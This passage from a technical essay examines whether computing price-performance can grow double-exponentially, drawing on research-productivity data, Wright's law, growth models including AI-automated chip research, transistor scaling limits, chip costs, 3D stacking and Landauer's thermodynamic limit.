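The table shows how sensitive the result is. In every row, W starts at 1 and initially grows by 20% a year, and N^λ grows by 5% a year. Both rates are logarithmic.

| φ | Eventual shape | After 20 years | After 40 years | After 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Exponential | 75 | 8,500 | 1.1 million |
| 0.98 | Exponential | 630 | 920 million | 1.4 × 10^20 |
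| 1.00 | Double exponential | 970 | 130 billion | 1.4 × 10^33 |
| 1.02 | Singularity | 1,600 | 3.5 × 10^15 | none: infinite in year 52 |

A value of φ slightly below 1 can still produce a temporary double exponential. If g is the growth rate of W, the general equation implies that

dg/dt = g[λn − (1 − φ)g]

This is the equation of a logistic curve, so the growth rate g follows an S-curve. While g is small, it rises almost exponentially, and W is hard to distinguish from a double exponential. Later, g levels off at λn/(1 − φ) and W becomes a plain exponential. Kurzweil's curve could therefore have been a good approximation for part of the twentieth century even if φ was never exactly 1. But this version of the theory gives no reason to extend the acceleration indefinitely.

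### Diminishing returns to chip research

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it took to sustain Moore's law. They estimated the effective number of researchers by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and dividing it by the wages of university graduates. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip grew at about 35% a year, doubling every two years.

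Research productivity, the growth achieved per researcher, therefore fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. If it had stayed constant, as it would with λ and φ both equal to 1, an 18-fold increase in effort would have produced 18 times the growth rate, and transistor counts would have been doubling every 40 days by 2014.

These figures also give an estimate of φ. When growth is steady, g = λn/(1 − φ), so 1 − φ = λn/g. If λ = 1, this is 0.068/0.35, or about 0.19, which puts φ near 0.8. Bloom and colleagues found that the industry-wide increase in effort ranged from 8-fold to 26-fold depending on which spending they counted, which puts φ between 0.78 and 0.86.

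Price-performance may have accelerated while transistor counts grew at a steady rate. But even if price-performance had followed Kurzweil's equation exactly from 1971 to 2014, its growth rate would have risen only 1.7-fold while research effort rose 18-fold. With λ equal to 1, φ would then be about 0.9.

A defender of the double exponential could keep φ at 1 by assuming a much lower λ. A value of 0.18 would reconcile Kurzweil's equation with the rise in research effort, but it would mean that doubling the number of researchers raised the growth rate by only 13%. Data on effort and progress alone cannot distinguish heavy duplication from ideas becoming harder to find. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a range of 0.0625 to 1 for λ in hardware research. Its central value for φ is about 0.92, with a range of 0 to 0.99. Every φ in that range implies exponential growth if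 research spending grows exponentially.

Progress in other fields, such as materials science, could also have helped chipmakers, but that would make research productivity look higher than it was, so it cannot explain the measured fall. The same applies to the use of computers to design chips. This is the feedback in Kurzweil's theory, and research productivity fell even though it was already operating.

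Underestimating early research would exaggerate the fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues tried to avoid this by including pioneers such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of their research total for 1971.

Kurzweil could reply that a new paradigm restores the productivity that the old one lost. Bloom and colleagues considered a general form of this argument, in which each product line runs into diminishing returns while inventors keep opening new lines. Research productivity across the US economy still fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century. That is evidence against the general argument, but their chip data cover only the integrated-circuit era and can't show what happened when transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

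Diminishing returns also mean that steady growth requires ever more research. Suppose research effort stopped growing when transistor counts were doubling every two years. The general equation with Bloom and colleagues' figures implies that the doubling time would lengthen to four years within about 15 years, even without physical limits.

### Wright's law

Wright's law attributes progress to production experience. The cost C of a unit falls as a power of cumulative production X:

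C = C₁X^(−w)

Every doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.5, for example, each doubling cuts the cost by 29%. When production grows exponentially at a rate g, cumulative production eventually grows at the same rate, and the cost falls exponentially at the constant rate wg. A double-exponential fall in cost therefore requires production to grow double-exponentially.

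Falling prices could make output accelerate, because buyers get more computing for the same money. Let X be all the computing capacity ever produced, and suppose that yearly spending N grows exponentially. Production each year is N/C, so

dX/dt = NX^w/C₁

This is the general equation with λ equal to 1 and φ equal to w. If w is below 1, price-performance eventually grows exponentially, at a constant rate. For instance, with w at 0.8 and spending growing by 10% a year, cumulative capacity would grow by 50% a year and the cost of computing would fall by 40% a year, in logarithmic terms.

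Kurzweil's first derivation corresponds to w = 1, if W stands for all the computing capacity produced so far. Wright's law can therefore produce a double exponential, but only if each doubling of cumulative capacity exactly halves the cost.

Cheaper computing may also raise total spending. If a 1% fall in price increases the quantity that people buy by ε%, the exponent φ becomes wε. A double exponential then requires wε to equal 1, so a technology with w = 0.8 would need ε = 1.25. Nothing in Wright's law requires the product to be exactly 1.

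### Record-breaking innovations and world output

In an appendix, Nagy and colleagues derive accelerating growth from the timing of inventions. They assume that an innovation's cost depends only on F(t), the probability that the innovation has arrived by time t. The costs of independent technologies should add, while their probabilities multiply. A logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so the cost must be proportional to −ln F(t).

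Each innovation depends on many separate requirements and arrives when engineers meet the last one. The latest of many independent dates tends to follow one of three standard probability distributions. If the distribution has a last possible date, performance grows hyperbolically towards that date. The other two give exponential growth and a slower power law, so none of the three gives a double exponential.

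The model shows that acceleration can arise without feedback from computers to research, but it does not predict which of the three distributions applies to computing.

Roodman's model of world output has a firmer basis in economics. In standard growth models, the economy reinvests part of its output in capital and skills, while technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of investment. Roodman lets the economy invest in technology and labour too. Suppose the world starts with one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology as well quadruples it. The economy can then use the larger output to triple every input, which multiplies output by nine, to 36. The growth rate rises because the economy has more to invest in each round.

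Roodman fitted a version of the model with random shocks to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The median date it gives for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. This growth is hyperbolic, so even if the model were successfully extended to computing, it would favour a hyperbola over a double exponential.

The fit also has weaknesses. Growth was faster in the nineteenth century than the model predicts from earlier data, and it has been slower than predicted since 1990. Roodman does not take the model's infinity literally. Innovations take time to spread, and a process that advances in steps of finite length can't reach infinity by a fixed date.

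The model's feedback from output to population has also weakened. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that when ideas become harder to find, even exponential growth needs a growing population to sustain it. Growth can accelerate if higher output leads to a larger population, which then produces more ideas. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a hyperbola through past population figures and, apparently in jest, predicted an infinite population on 13 November 2026. But world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

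### If AI does the chip research

AI could replace the missing feedback from population. When computing becomes cheaper, a laboratory can run more AI researchers for the same money. If those researchers improve chips, research effort would grow along with price-performance.

In the general equation, suppose that AI does all the chip research and that its labour equals spending on computers, K, times price-performance, W. Replacing N with KW gives

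dW/dt = cK^λW^(λ+φ)

With K constant, growth becomes singular if λ + φ is above 1, or equivalently if λ/(1 − φ) is above 1. This ratio can be calculated from Bloom and colleagues' figures without knowing λ, because it equals the growth rate of transistor counts (35%) divided by the growth rate of research effort (6.8%), or about 5. By this measure, diminishing returns to chip research are too weak to stop an AI-driven acceleration, although they have been strong enough to undermine Kurzweil's derivation.

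The lack of such an acceleration in the past is weak evidence against it. In one of Moravec's 1999 models, people add knowledge at a steady pace and computers add a gradually increasing amount. Growth is almost exponential while the computers' contribution is small. When they contribute 1% as much as people, the growth rate is only 1% higher. Once they contribute as much as people, the model reaches infinity within one of the original doubling times. That timing depends on Moravec's optimistic assumption that V = exp(W).

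Past growth rates may exaggerate how useful a sudden increase in research labour would be. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual inference, applied to algorithms rather than chips, that research will accelerate explosively if its results have grown faster than its inputs. As the title suggests, this acceleration could be delayed because researchers can't do all their work in parallel. Bloom and colleagues also expect more duplication when research doubles in one year than when it grows gradually. Chip research expanded 18-fold over 43 years, but AI labour could expand much faster.

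Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model feedback between several research sectors. Progress in one sector helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, they fully automate software research and automate 5% of research in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. Explosive growth may therefore not require full automation of chip research if software improves quickly, though the result depends on how strongly progress in one sector helps the others.

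Ord's main objection to a singularity is that each round of improvement takes time. Ord discusses a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers sustain Moore's law. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. This works only if the time engineers need to design and manufacture new chips can shrink toward zero. Ord considers that highly unlikely, and suggests that designing a successor to EUV lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on chips, is part of a feedback loop that takes decades.

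If each round of improvement takes a fixed time, growth can accelerate but cannot become infinite in finite time. Ord gives the example of a technology whose level, A, rises by A² each round. This would be hyperbolic growth in continuous time. In fixed steps, once A is large, each round roughly squares it and so doubles its logarithm, which produces a double exponential. Other powers above 1 also produce one, which weakens the objection that a double exponential needs one exact exponent.

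However, this kind of double exponential would not return hardware to Kurzweil's curve, because it would eventually grow much faster. With λ equal to 1 and φ equal to 0.8, the exponent in the AI-driven equation is 1.8, so the logarithm of price-performance would eventually grow 1.8-fold per round. If each round took two years, the logarithm would double about every 2.4 years, whereas the height of Kurzweil's curve above its floor takes 57 years to double. The mechanism also cannot explain the twentieth-century record, since people did most of the research then.

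Ord thinks a temporary acceleration is more plausible. As AI takes over research, each round takes less time and growth speeds up. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a faster exponential, then eventually levels off. For chips, this would look more like a piecewise exponential with a gradual break than a lasting double exponential.

How soon AI could speed up chip development is uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that better chips already power better chip-design tools, but cites computer hardware as a field where maintaining the same rate of progress has required much more research labour. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) reviews how hardware developers have shortened individual stages of their work. AI agents now make it easier to generate, repair and verify candidate designs, but benchmarks from 2023 to 2026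 do not establish that these agents can deliver working chips. Faster design also would not shorten the time needed to build factories and manufacture chips.

Even with automated research, *GATE* caps hardware efficiency at between 10^21 and 10^25 computations per dollar, based on the current hardware paradigm. From a starting value of 10^17, the low end of the model's range, efficiency could improve by a factor of between ten thousand and a hundred million. Within that paradigm, faster research would get hardware to the cap sooner but would not raise it.

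## How far transistors can still shrink, and what they cost

A cap like the one in *GATE* depends largely on transistors, the electrical switches that make up processors. In a transistor, a strip of silicon called the channel connects two terminals, the source and the drain. A thin layer of insulator separates the channel from a third terminal, the gate. In the usual design, the channel blocks current until a voltage on the gate draws electrons into it. CMOS circuits pair such transistors with others that work the opposite way, so one of each pair is off when the circuit is idle.

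### Why shrinking once improved everything

In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink all of a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor. If the factor is 0.7, each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip, and each switches about 1.4 times as fast. The energy of a switch is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage. Capacitance and voltage each fall by 30%, so a switch takes about a third as much energy. The chip therefore uses about the same total power, even with twice as many transistors switching 1.4 times as often.

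The new chip can therefore do 2.8 times as much work with the same area and power. Computation also becomes much cheaper, as long as it costs little more to process each wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once.

This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s because the voltage stopped falling. A transistor never turns off completely. Below the threshold, the gate voltage at which it turns on, each 60-millivolt drop in gate voltage cuts the leakage current by at most a factor of ten at room temperature. This limit comes from the thermal energy of the electrons, so a smaller transistor of the same kind can't improve on it. A chip that runs fast on a lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold, and each 60 millivolts taken off the threshold increases leakage about tenfold.

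If a transistor's dimensions shrink by 30% and its voltage stays the same, the energy it uses each time it switches falls by only 30%. Twice as many transistors then need 1.4 times the power at the old clock speed, or twice the power at the faster speed that Dennard's rule allowed. Chipmakers gave up most of the extra speed, which is why clock speeds levelled off around 2004.

### What "2 nm" measures

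A name such as "2 nm" (two nanometres, or billionths of a metre) refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, called a node. According to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, the number has not matched any physical structure on the chip since about the 22 or 28 nm generation. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* calls the names marketing, though each new one promises a better chip. It recommends looking instead at the gate pitch (the distance from one gate to the next), the metal pitch (the spacing of the wires) and the height of a standard circuit cell.

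N3E, a "3 nm" process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, has a gate pitch of 48 nm and a minimum metal pitch of 23 nm, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead*. The gate takes up little of the gate pitch. SemiWiki's *Standard Cell Scaling* explains that the pitch also has to fit an electrical contact and two insulating spacers. Semiconductor Digest reports that Intel researchers have made transistors with gates 6 nm long, but with a gate pitch of 45 nm.

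Density is also rising more slowly than the process names suggest. If every dimension shrank in proportion to the number in the name, density would rise by the square of the ratio between the old and new numbers. The table compares that increase with the gains TSMC gives for its 2 nm process, for A14 and for A13, which it announced in 2026. The A stands for angstroms, or tenths of a nanometre.

| Step | Production | Density gain the names suggest | TSMC's figure |
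|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm to 2 nm | 2025 | 2.3 times | over 1.15 times |
| 2 nm to A14 | 2028 | 2.0 times | over 1.2 times |
| A14 to A13 | 2029 | 1.2 times | 1.06 times |
| All three steps | | 5.3 times | about 1.5 times |

TSMC's figures mix the density of whole chips with that of logic circuits, so the total is approximate. If the 3 nm generation dates from 2023, a 1.5-fold gain by 2029 means density doubles about every ten or eleven years, compared with every two years under Moore's law.

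### Leakage, tunnelling and atoms

The critic of moridinamael's curve was right that a transistor can't be smaller than an atom, but other limits will stop transistors shrinking before then. The memory cells on a processor are among its densest circuits, and each usually has six transistors. In TSMC's 2 nm process, a cell covers about 0.0175 square micrometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*. Each transistor's share of that area equals a square 54 nm wide, about a hundred times the 0.54 nm distance at which silicon's crystal pattern repeats.

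Leakage is one reason transistors stay so large. When the source and drain are close together, the drain's voltage can pull current through the channel even when the gate is meant to block it. Engineers have responded by surrounding more of the channel with the gate, on three sides in the FinFET and on all sides in the nanosheet transistors of the 2 nm generation. They also make the channel thinner. The journalist Dave Lammers reports that Intel thinned it to 3 nm without slowing the electrons, but that in thinner channels they scattered off the surfaces and the transistor conducted less well.

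Electrons can tunnel through a barrier that should stop them, and this quantum effect becomes exponentially more likely as the barrier gets thinner. *Predicting GPU Performance*, a 2022 forecast by Epoch AI, surveys estimates of the sizes at which this and other effects become prohibitive. An ideal layer of silicon oxide must be at least 0.7 nm thick to insulate the gate, and roughness adds another 0.6 nm. Chipmakers avoided this limit by switching to insulators that work at greater thickness. Electrons can also tunnel straight from source to drain, which becomes a problem when the gate is about 1 to 3 nm long.

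Random thermal motion may set a higher minimum. The magazine Asterisk cites a 2015 estimate that a gate shorter than 4 to 5 nm would let a transistor switch on and off at random. That limit depends on the material, and a team at Tsinghua University has built a transistor from graphene and molybdenum disulfide with a 0.34 nm gate. Putting hundreds of billions of these transistors on a chip would be much harder than making one in a laboratory.

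Forecasts of these limits have a mixed record. An industry white paper described in Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* forecast that traditional scaling would end by about 2024 and that channels would stop shrinking at around 12 nm. Intel's research devices have 6 nm gates, half that length. The forecast was more accurate about pitch, predicting that engineers would run out of room for the contacts.

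The Belgian research institute imec now expects the gate pitch to stop shrinking in 2030, with the A10 node, according to Tom's Hardware. An earlier imec roadmap, covered in eeNews Europe's *IMEC semiconductor roadmap shows end of metal-pitch scaling*, showed the metal pitch, or wire spacing, levelling off at 12 to 16 nm in the same year. That is smaller than N3E's by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9. The lengths in node names will keep falling anyway, and imec's roadmap reaches "0.3 nm" by 2038, which is less than the distance over which silicon's crystal pattern repeats.

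### Epoch AI's forecast for GPUs

Epoch AI built a model to estimate when GPUs will reach such limits, using data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Of the features it tested, the number of cores and the process size (the number in the node's name) gave the best balance of fit and simplicity. Together they explain 95% of the variation in the logarithm of 32-bit speed. In the fitted equation, doubling the cores raises speed by 89%, while halving the process size with the same number of cores raises it by 32%.

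Epoch AI then extended both trends until they reached a limit. In most runs of the model, process size stops shrinking between 0.7 and about 3 nm. Designers can still add cores after that by using fewer transistors per core, down to a minimum based on past GPUs, some of which had as few as 600,000 transistors per core. In the median run, shrinking ends in 2030 and all progress ends in 2033, with a range of roughly 2027 to 2035 for the latter. The top speed is 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s at 32 bits, excluding tensor cores.

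GPUs have already entered that range.

| GPU | Year | 32-bit speed, FLOP/s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 1.6 × 10^14 | 750 W |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 2025 | 1.0 × 10^14 | 575 W |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 1.3 × 10^14 | probably over 1,000 W |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 3.2 × 10^14 | probably over 2,000 W |

The MI300X figures come from ASBIS's *AMD Delivers Leadership Portfolio of Data Center AI Solutions*, the RTX 5090 figures from TechPowerUp, and the Rubin figures from HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. AMD has published the MI455X's speed but not its power consumption, which ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) puts above 2 kilowatts.

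Between AMD's two chips, 32-bit speed doubled in about 2.8 years, close to the 2.7 years that Epoch AI measured for top GPUs before 2022. At that pace, a GPU would reach 10^15 FLOP/s around 2031. The forecast has held up so far, but a plain exponential would have predicted the same speeds. The forecast differs in predicting that progress will stop, which can't be tested yet.

The model may also be right for the wrong reason. It assumes transistors keep shrinking at their old pace until they reach the limit, but TSMC's density figures show the shrinking has already slowed. AMD and Nvidia have compensated by putting more silicon in each GPU. AMD's MI455X contains eight compute dies (separate pieces of silicon), and Nvidia builds Rubin from two dies, each as large as its supplier can print. The MI455X also needs at least 2.7 times the power of the MI300X for 1.9 times the 32-bit speed. Epoch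 AI itself points out that a larger GPU offers more performance but not more performance per dollar.

Epoch AI puts the ceiling at 10^22 to 10^23 operations per dollar, assuming that a GPU lasts three years. This is an error, because that is the total number of operations one such GPU would perform in three years, which equals operations per dollar only if the GPU costs a dollar. If it cost $1,000, the ceiling would be 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s per $1,000, a level that Kurzweil's equation reached between 2016 and 2020.

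Epoch AI left out tensor cores, three-dimensional chips and other kinds of computer, so neither version is a ceiling on AI computing in general. With its matrix circuits, the MI455X already performs 2 × 10^16 operations per second at 8 bits, about eight times as many as the MI300X.

### Building upwards

Kurzweil proposed stacking circuits in layers to get around the limit on transistor size. The commenter who questioned moridinamael's fit agreed that this would put more transistors on a chip but thought it would help little. The commenter's reasons were that stacking doesn't make transistors more efficient and that most of them would have to stay off most of the time.

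The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Heat leaves a chip through its surface, so two layers of logic produce twice the heat per square millimetre unless each layer uses half the power. But instead of switching some transistors off, designers can run them all more slowly. Power is proportional to clock speed times the square of the voltage, and a slower clock allows a lower voltage. If voltage could fall in proportion to clock speed, power would fall with the cube of the speed. Two layers could then each run at 79% of the original speed on half the power, and together do 59% more work than one layer at full speed.

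By the same arithmetic, ten layers would do 4.6 times as much work, but the voltage would have to fall by more than half. A chip that runs at 0.7 volts would have to run at about 0.32 volts, which is near or below the threshold voltage of many transistors. Extra layers of logic therefore increase the work done by less than their number suggests, and only up to a limit.

Stacking circuits in layers also helps by shortening the wires. Folding a flat circuit into four layers halves its width and the length of its longest wires. Much of a processor's energy goes into moving data along wires, so a stacked chip can use less energy for the same calculation even if its transistors are no better.

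AMD's MI455X shows how far manufacturers have taken this. It has two large dies that hold cache, which is fast memory for data the processor will soon need again. Tom's Hardware reports that four compute dies sit on top of each. Jon Peddie Research says the bonding method, which joins the dies with very dense connections, improves performance per watt. According to AMD's description of the architecture, the main cache is six times as large as in the previous model, the MI355X, and the larger caches are among several changes that reduce data movement. But AMD stacked compute dies on memory rather than on other compute dies, which fits the commenter's point about heat, since memory generally produces less.

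Stacking can also lower costs, because each part of the processor can use the cheapest suitable process. The memory cells used in cache were the same size in TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm generations and became only about 20% denser at 2 nm. PhoneArena's *TSMC officially enters the 2nm chipset realm* gives reported wafer prices of $20,000 at 3 nm and $30,000 at 2 nm. At those prices and equal yields, each bit of cache costs about 25% more at 2 nm than at 3 nm. AMD makes the MI455X's compute dies at 2 nm and its cache dies at 3 nm.

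Memory chips have gone much further in building upwards. Flash memory, which stores data without power, has hundreds of layers, and Samsung has predicted 1,000 by 2030, according to Asterisk. Manufacturers etch through many of these layers at once, so an extra layer adds little to the cost. The working memory in AI chips is more sensitive to heat because it loses data faster when hot and must refresh it more often, which produces more heat. Asterisk reported that stacks of more than 12 layers might be infeasible for that reason.

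The next step for logic is to stack the two transistors of a CMOS pair, a design called a complementary field-effect transistor (CFET). Lammers reports that TSMC researchers have built a working inverter, the simplest logic circuit, this way at a 48 nm gate pitch. Manufacturers can build the layers separately and bond them, or build both on one wafer, which could take fewer steps but makes good performance harder to achieve. According to Asterisk, stacking could double density. Even if that doubled price-performance, it would provide less than a year of growth on Kurzweil's curve.

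TSMC also plans to put more dies side by side. Its largest packages now have 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can print at once. It plans to offer packages with 14 times that area in 2028, which would hold about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of memory, and stacks of two A14 dies in 2029. Larger packages let more silicon work together without slow links between chips, but the buyer pays for all of it.

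### The cost of a transistor

For decades, density rose much faster than the cost of processing a wafer, so each transistor became cheaper. Asterisk, using data from the consultancy International Business Strategies, says the decline in cost stopped in 2011 with the 28 nm generation. By its account, the cost of a transistor has risen since then, and at 3 nm it was about what it had been around 2005.

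Other evidence suggests that the cost per transistor kept falling for longer. According to the white paper that projected an end to scaling around 2024, smaller pitches had so far kept reducing the cost of a die and would probably do so until that year. GPU prices also suggest a longer decline. Coyle and Hampton's trend implies that 32-bit GPU computation per dollar rose about 14-fold between 2011 and 2022. In Epoch AI's data, the number of transistors on a GPU doubled every 2.68 years and the speed of the median GPU doubled every 2.34 years, so speed per transistor would have grown only about 1.5-fold over that period. Together, these trends imply that the price buyers paid per transistor fell roughly ninefold.

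This evidence is indirect, because the price of a graphics card also covers memory, the circuit board and the seller's margin. Savings on those could explain part of the ninefold fall but are unlikely to explain all of it, so transistors in GPUs probably kept getting cheaper for some years after 2011.

The latest generation fits the pessimistic account better. A 2 nm wafer reportedly costs 50% more than a 3 nm wafer and holds about 15% more transistors, so each transistor costs about 30% more.

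Some of that increase reflects TSMC's pricing. The Russian news report *Кремниевые пластины TSMC дорожают, а японцы из Rapidus хотят переманить клиентов* (2026) says that TSMC planned to charge 15% more for 3 nm wafers from the second half of 2026. It also says that Rapidus, a Japanese competitor, plans to sell 2 nm wafers for about $18,500 to $21,500. If Rapidus matched TSMC's density and yield, its transistors would cost 7% to 20% less than TSMC's 3 nm transistors at the price before the increase. Rapidus still has to show that it can deliver at that price. TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* says that TSMC plans further increases of up to 10% in 2027.

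Factories account for another large part of the cost. PhoneArena reports that a 2 nm factory producing 50,000 wafers a month costs $28 billion. Spread over five years at full capacity, that is about $9,300 per wafer, nearly a third of the reported price.

Printing finer patterns is also expensive. James, in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, attributes the higher cost of 3 nm chips to layers that need more than one exposure in an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. TSMC returned to single exposures for some layers of its N3E process, which made it cheaper but less dense. High-NA EUV, a newer type of machine, can print finer patterns in one exposure, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that TSMC has no plans to use it through 2029.

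### Denser chips without cheaper computation

If memory, packaging and margins stay in proportion, a chip's price-performance is the number of transistors per wafer, times the computation each transistor does per second, divided by the wafer's cost. Under Dennard scaling, each generation doubled the number of transistors per wafer and made each transistor 1.4 times as fast, while the cost of a wafer rose much less.

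According to TSMC, moving from 3 nm to 2 nm fits 15% more transistors on a wafer and runs them 15% faster at the same power. A wafer therefore yields 32% more computation, but it costs 50% more, so a company that moved an existing design would get about 12% less computation per dollar of silicon. If a 2 nm wafer cost $20,000, the same as a 3 nm wafer, the company would get about 32% more. Even at the higher price it might move, because TSMC offers a 30% cut in power as an alternative to the extra speed, which would make the chips cheaper to run.

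Most of the recent improvement has therefore come from chip design. The MI455X has 72% more transistors than the MI355X and four times its peak speed at 4 and 8 bits, so each transistor contributes 2.3 times as much speed. At 32 bits, where designers have fewer shortcuts, each transistor contributes about 16% more.

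## The minimum energy of a computation

Every operation on a conventional chip turns electricity into heat, and thermodynamics sets a minimum for that heat, however cheap the chip becomes. The commenter who questioned moridinamael's curve mentioned this minimum, called Landauer's limit, and the size of atoms. Current chips use far more energy than this limit, but thermal noise and the energy needed to charge wires will stop conventional designs well before they reach it.

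### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer must release heat whenever it deletes information. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) uses addition as an example. A computer that adds 2 and 2 and keeps only the answer has deleted information, because the inputs could also have been 1 and 3.

The size of the minimum follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy cannot fall. The entropy of a system is k times the natural logarithm of the number of states it could be in, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A bit that could be 0 or 1 therefore has entropy k ln 2. After the computer resets it to 0, the bit has only one possible state, so its entropy is zero. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2 of entropy. Heat Q raises the entropy of surroundings at temperature T by Q/T, so Q must be at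 least kT ln 2.

At 300 K, or 27 °C, the limit is about 2.87 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit, the value used in *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) and many other papers. One joule could erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. Even an ideal device would need slightly more energy. According to *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026), a device can reach the limit only if it stays in equilibrium throughout, which would take forever.

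### Thermal noise and wires

A transistor holds back electrons with an energy barrier, and random thermal motion occasionally carries some of them over it. The probability that a fluctuation exceeds an energy E is roughly e^(−E/kT). If the barrier is only kT ln 2, that probability is one half, which makes the bit too unreliable to use.

Nvidia's H100 shows how high the barrier has to be. The chip has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip performs about 1.5 × 10^19 switching operations per second. If every fluctuation above the barrier caused an error, the barrier would have to be about 44 kT to limit errors to one a second, and 61 kT to limit them to one a year. The higher figure is almost 90 times Landauer's limit. The commenter on moridinamael's post allowed more than 100 kT per erased bit.

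Chipmakers are already approaching this range. In *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, Frank and Edwards (2023) calculate from an industry roadmap that the energy in a single transistor channel will be about 30 kT in 2028. But a logic circuit has several channels and must also charge the wires connecting it to other circuits. They expect the energy of a complete logic signal to reach a minimum of about 2 × 10^-16 joules, or roughly 48,000 kT, around 2030.

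Charging a wire takes ½CV² of energy, where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the voltage. A centimetre of wire on current chips has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads, so charging one micrometre at 0.7 volts takes about 17,000 times Landauer's limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, found that the capacitance per centimetre did not fall between 2007 and 2022. Making wires thinner reduces their capacitance by less than it raises their resistance, so signals take longer to arrive. Spacing wires further apart would also reduce capacitance, but it would make the chip larger and the wires longer.

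Transistors have become smaller while the total length of wire on a chip has grown, so wires now probably account for most of the energy. According to Ho and colleagues, the arithmetic in a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (10^-15 joules each), sending one bit across a chip takes about 600, and reading one bit from external memory takes about 5,000.

### Why refrigeration does not lower the limit

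Cooling a chip doesn't lower the minimum energy needed to erase a bit once refrigeration is included. Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so a chip at 3 K could in principle erase a bit with a hundredth of the energy it needs at 300 K, but a refrigerator then has to pump the heat into a warm room. By Carnot's theorem, moving heat Q from a cold temperature T₁ to a warm one T₂ takes at least Q(T₂/T₁ − 1) of work. Adding the chip's own energy, Q, gives a minimum total of QT₂/T₁. If Q is Landauer's limit, kT₁ ln 2, the total is kT₂ ln 2, the same as for an uncooled chip at T₂.

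*'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes, for example, a superconducting memory bit from 2026. Each flip takes an estimated five times the limit at −269 °C, about 4 K. With an ideal refrigerator, the total energy including cooling would be five times the limit at room temperature. Real refrigerators need more energy, and Amir reports that cooling considerably reduces the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over current chips.

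Cooling can still help a chip that uses far more energy than the limit. Cold transistors leak less, so they can run at a lower voltage. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) describes a programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, that aims for 25 times the performance per watt at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. An ideal refrigerator at that temperature would use 2.9 joules for every joule of heat it removed. If the target excludes the refrigerator's power, including it would reduce the gain to about sixfold at most.

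### How far current chips are from the limit

The H100 draws 700 watts and performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so each operation takes about 7 × 10^-13 joules. That is 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. But each operation erases many bits, so the gap between the energy it uses and the minimum it needs depends heavily on how many bits one counts.

Ho and colleagues estimate that a simple 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors, of which perhaps 480 switch in each operation. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, because much of the chip handles control, memory and other number formats. If a tenth of them switch, that is about 15,000 switches per operation. In the table, each switch counts as one erased bit, which is a simplification.

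| Minimum for comparison | Energy in joules | H100's energy as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| One erased bit | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 240 million |
| 480 erased bits, for a simple multiplier | 1.4 × 10^-18 | 510,000 |
| 15,000 erased bits, for the whole chip | 4.3 × 10^-17 | 16,000 |
| 15,000 switches at 61 kT each | 3.8 × 10^-15 | 180 |

The same chip therefore uses 240 million times or 180 times the minimum energy, depending on the comparison. Published estimates differ for the same reason. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a range of a thousand to a million times Landauer's limit per switch for modern logic gates, and *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) gives a typical factor of 100,000. *Deterministic Retrieval at Scale* (2026) gives a factor of about 10 billion for current hardware. That would be about 29,000 femtojoules, enough to read six bits from external memory, so the estimate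 must cover more than one arithmetic operation on a chip like the H100.

*Photons = Tokens* also gives a factor of 10^19 to 10^20 for a language model generating one token (a word or part of a word). Generating a token takes about 10^12 arithmetic operations, each of which erases many bits.

### The ceiling for conventional chips

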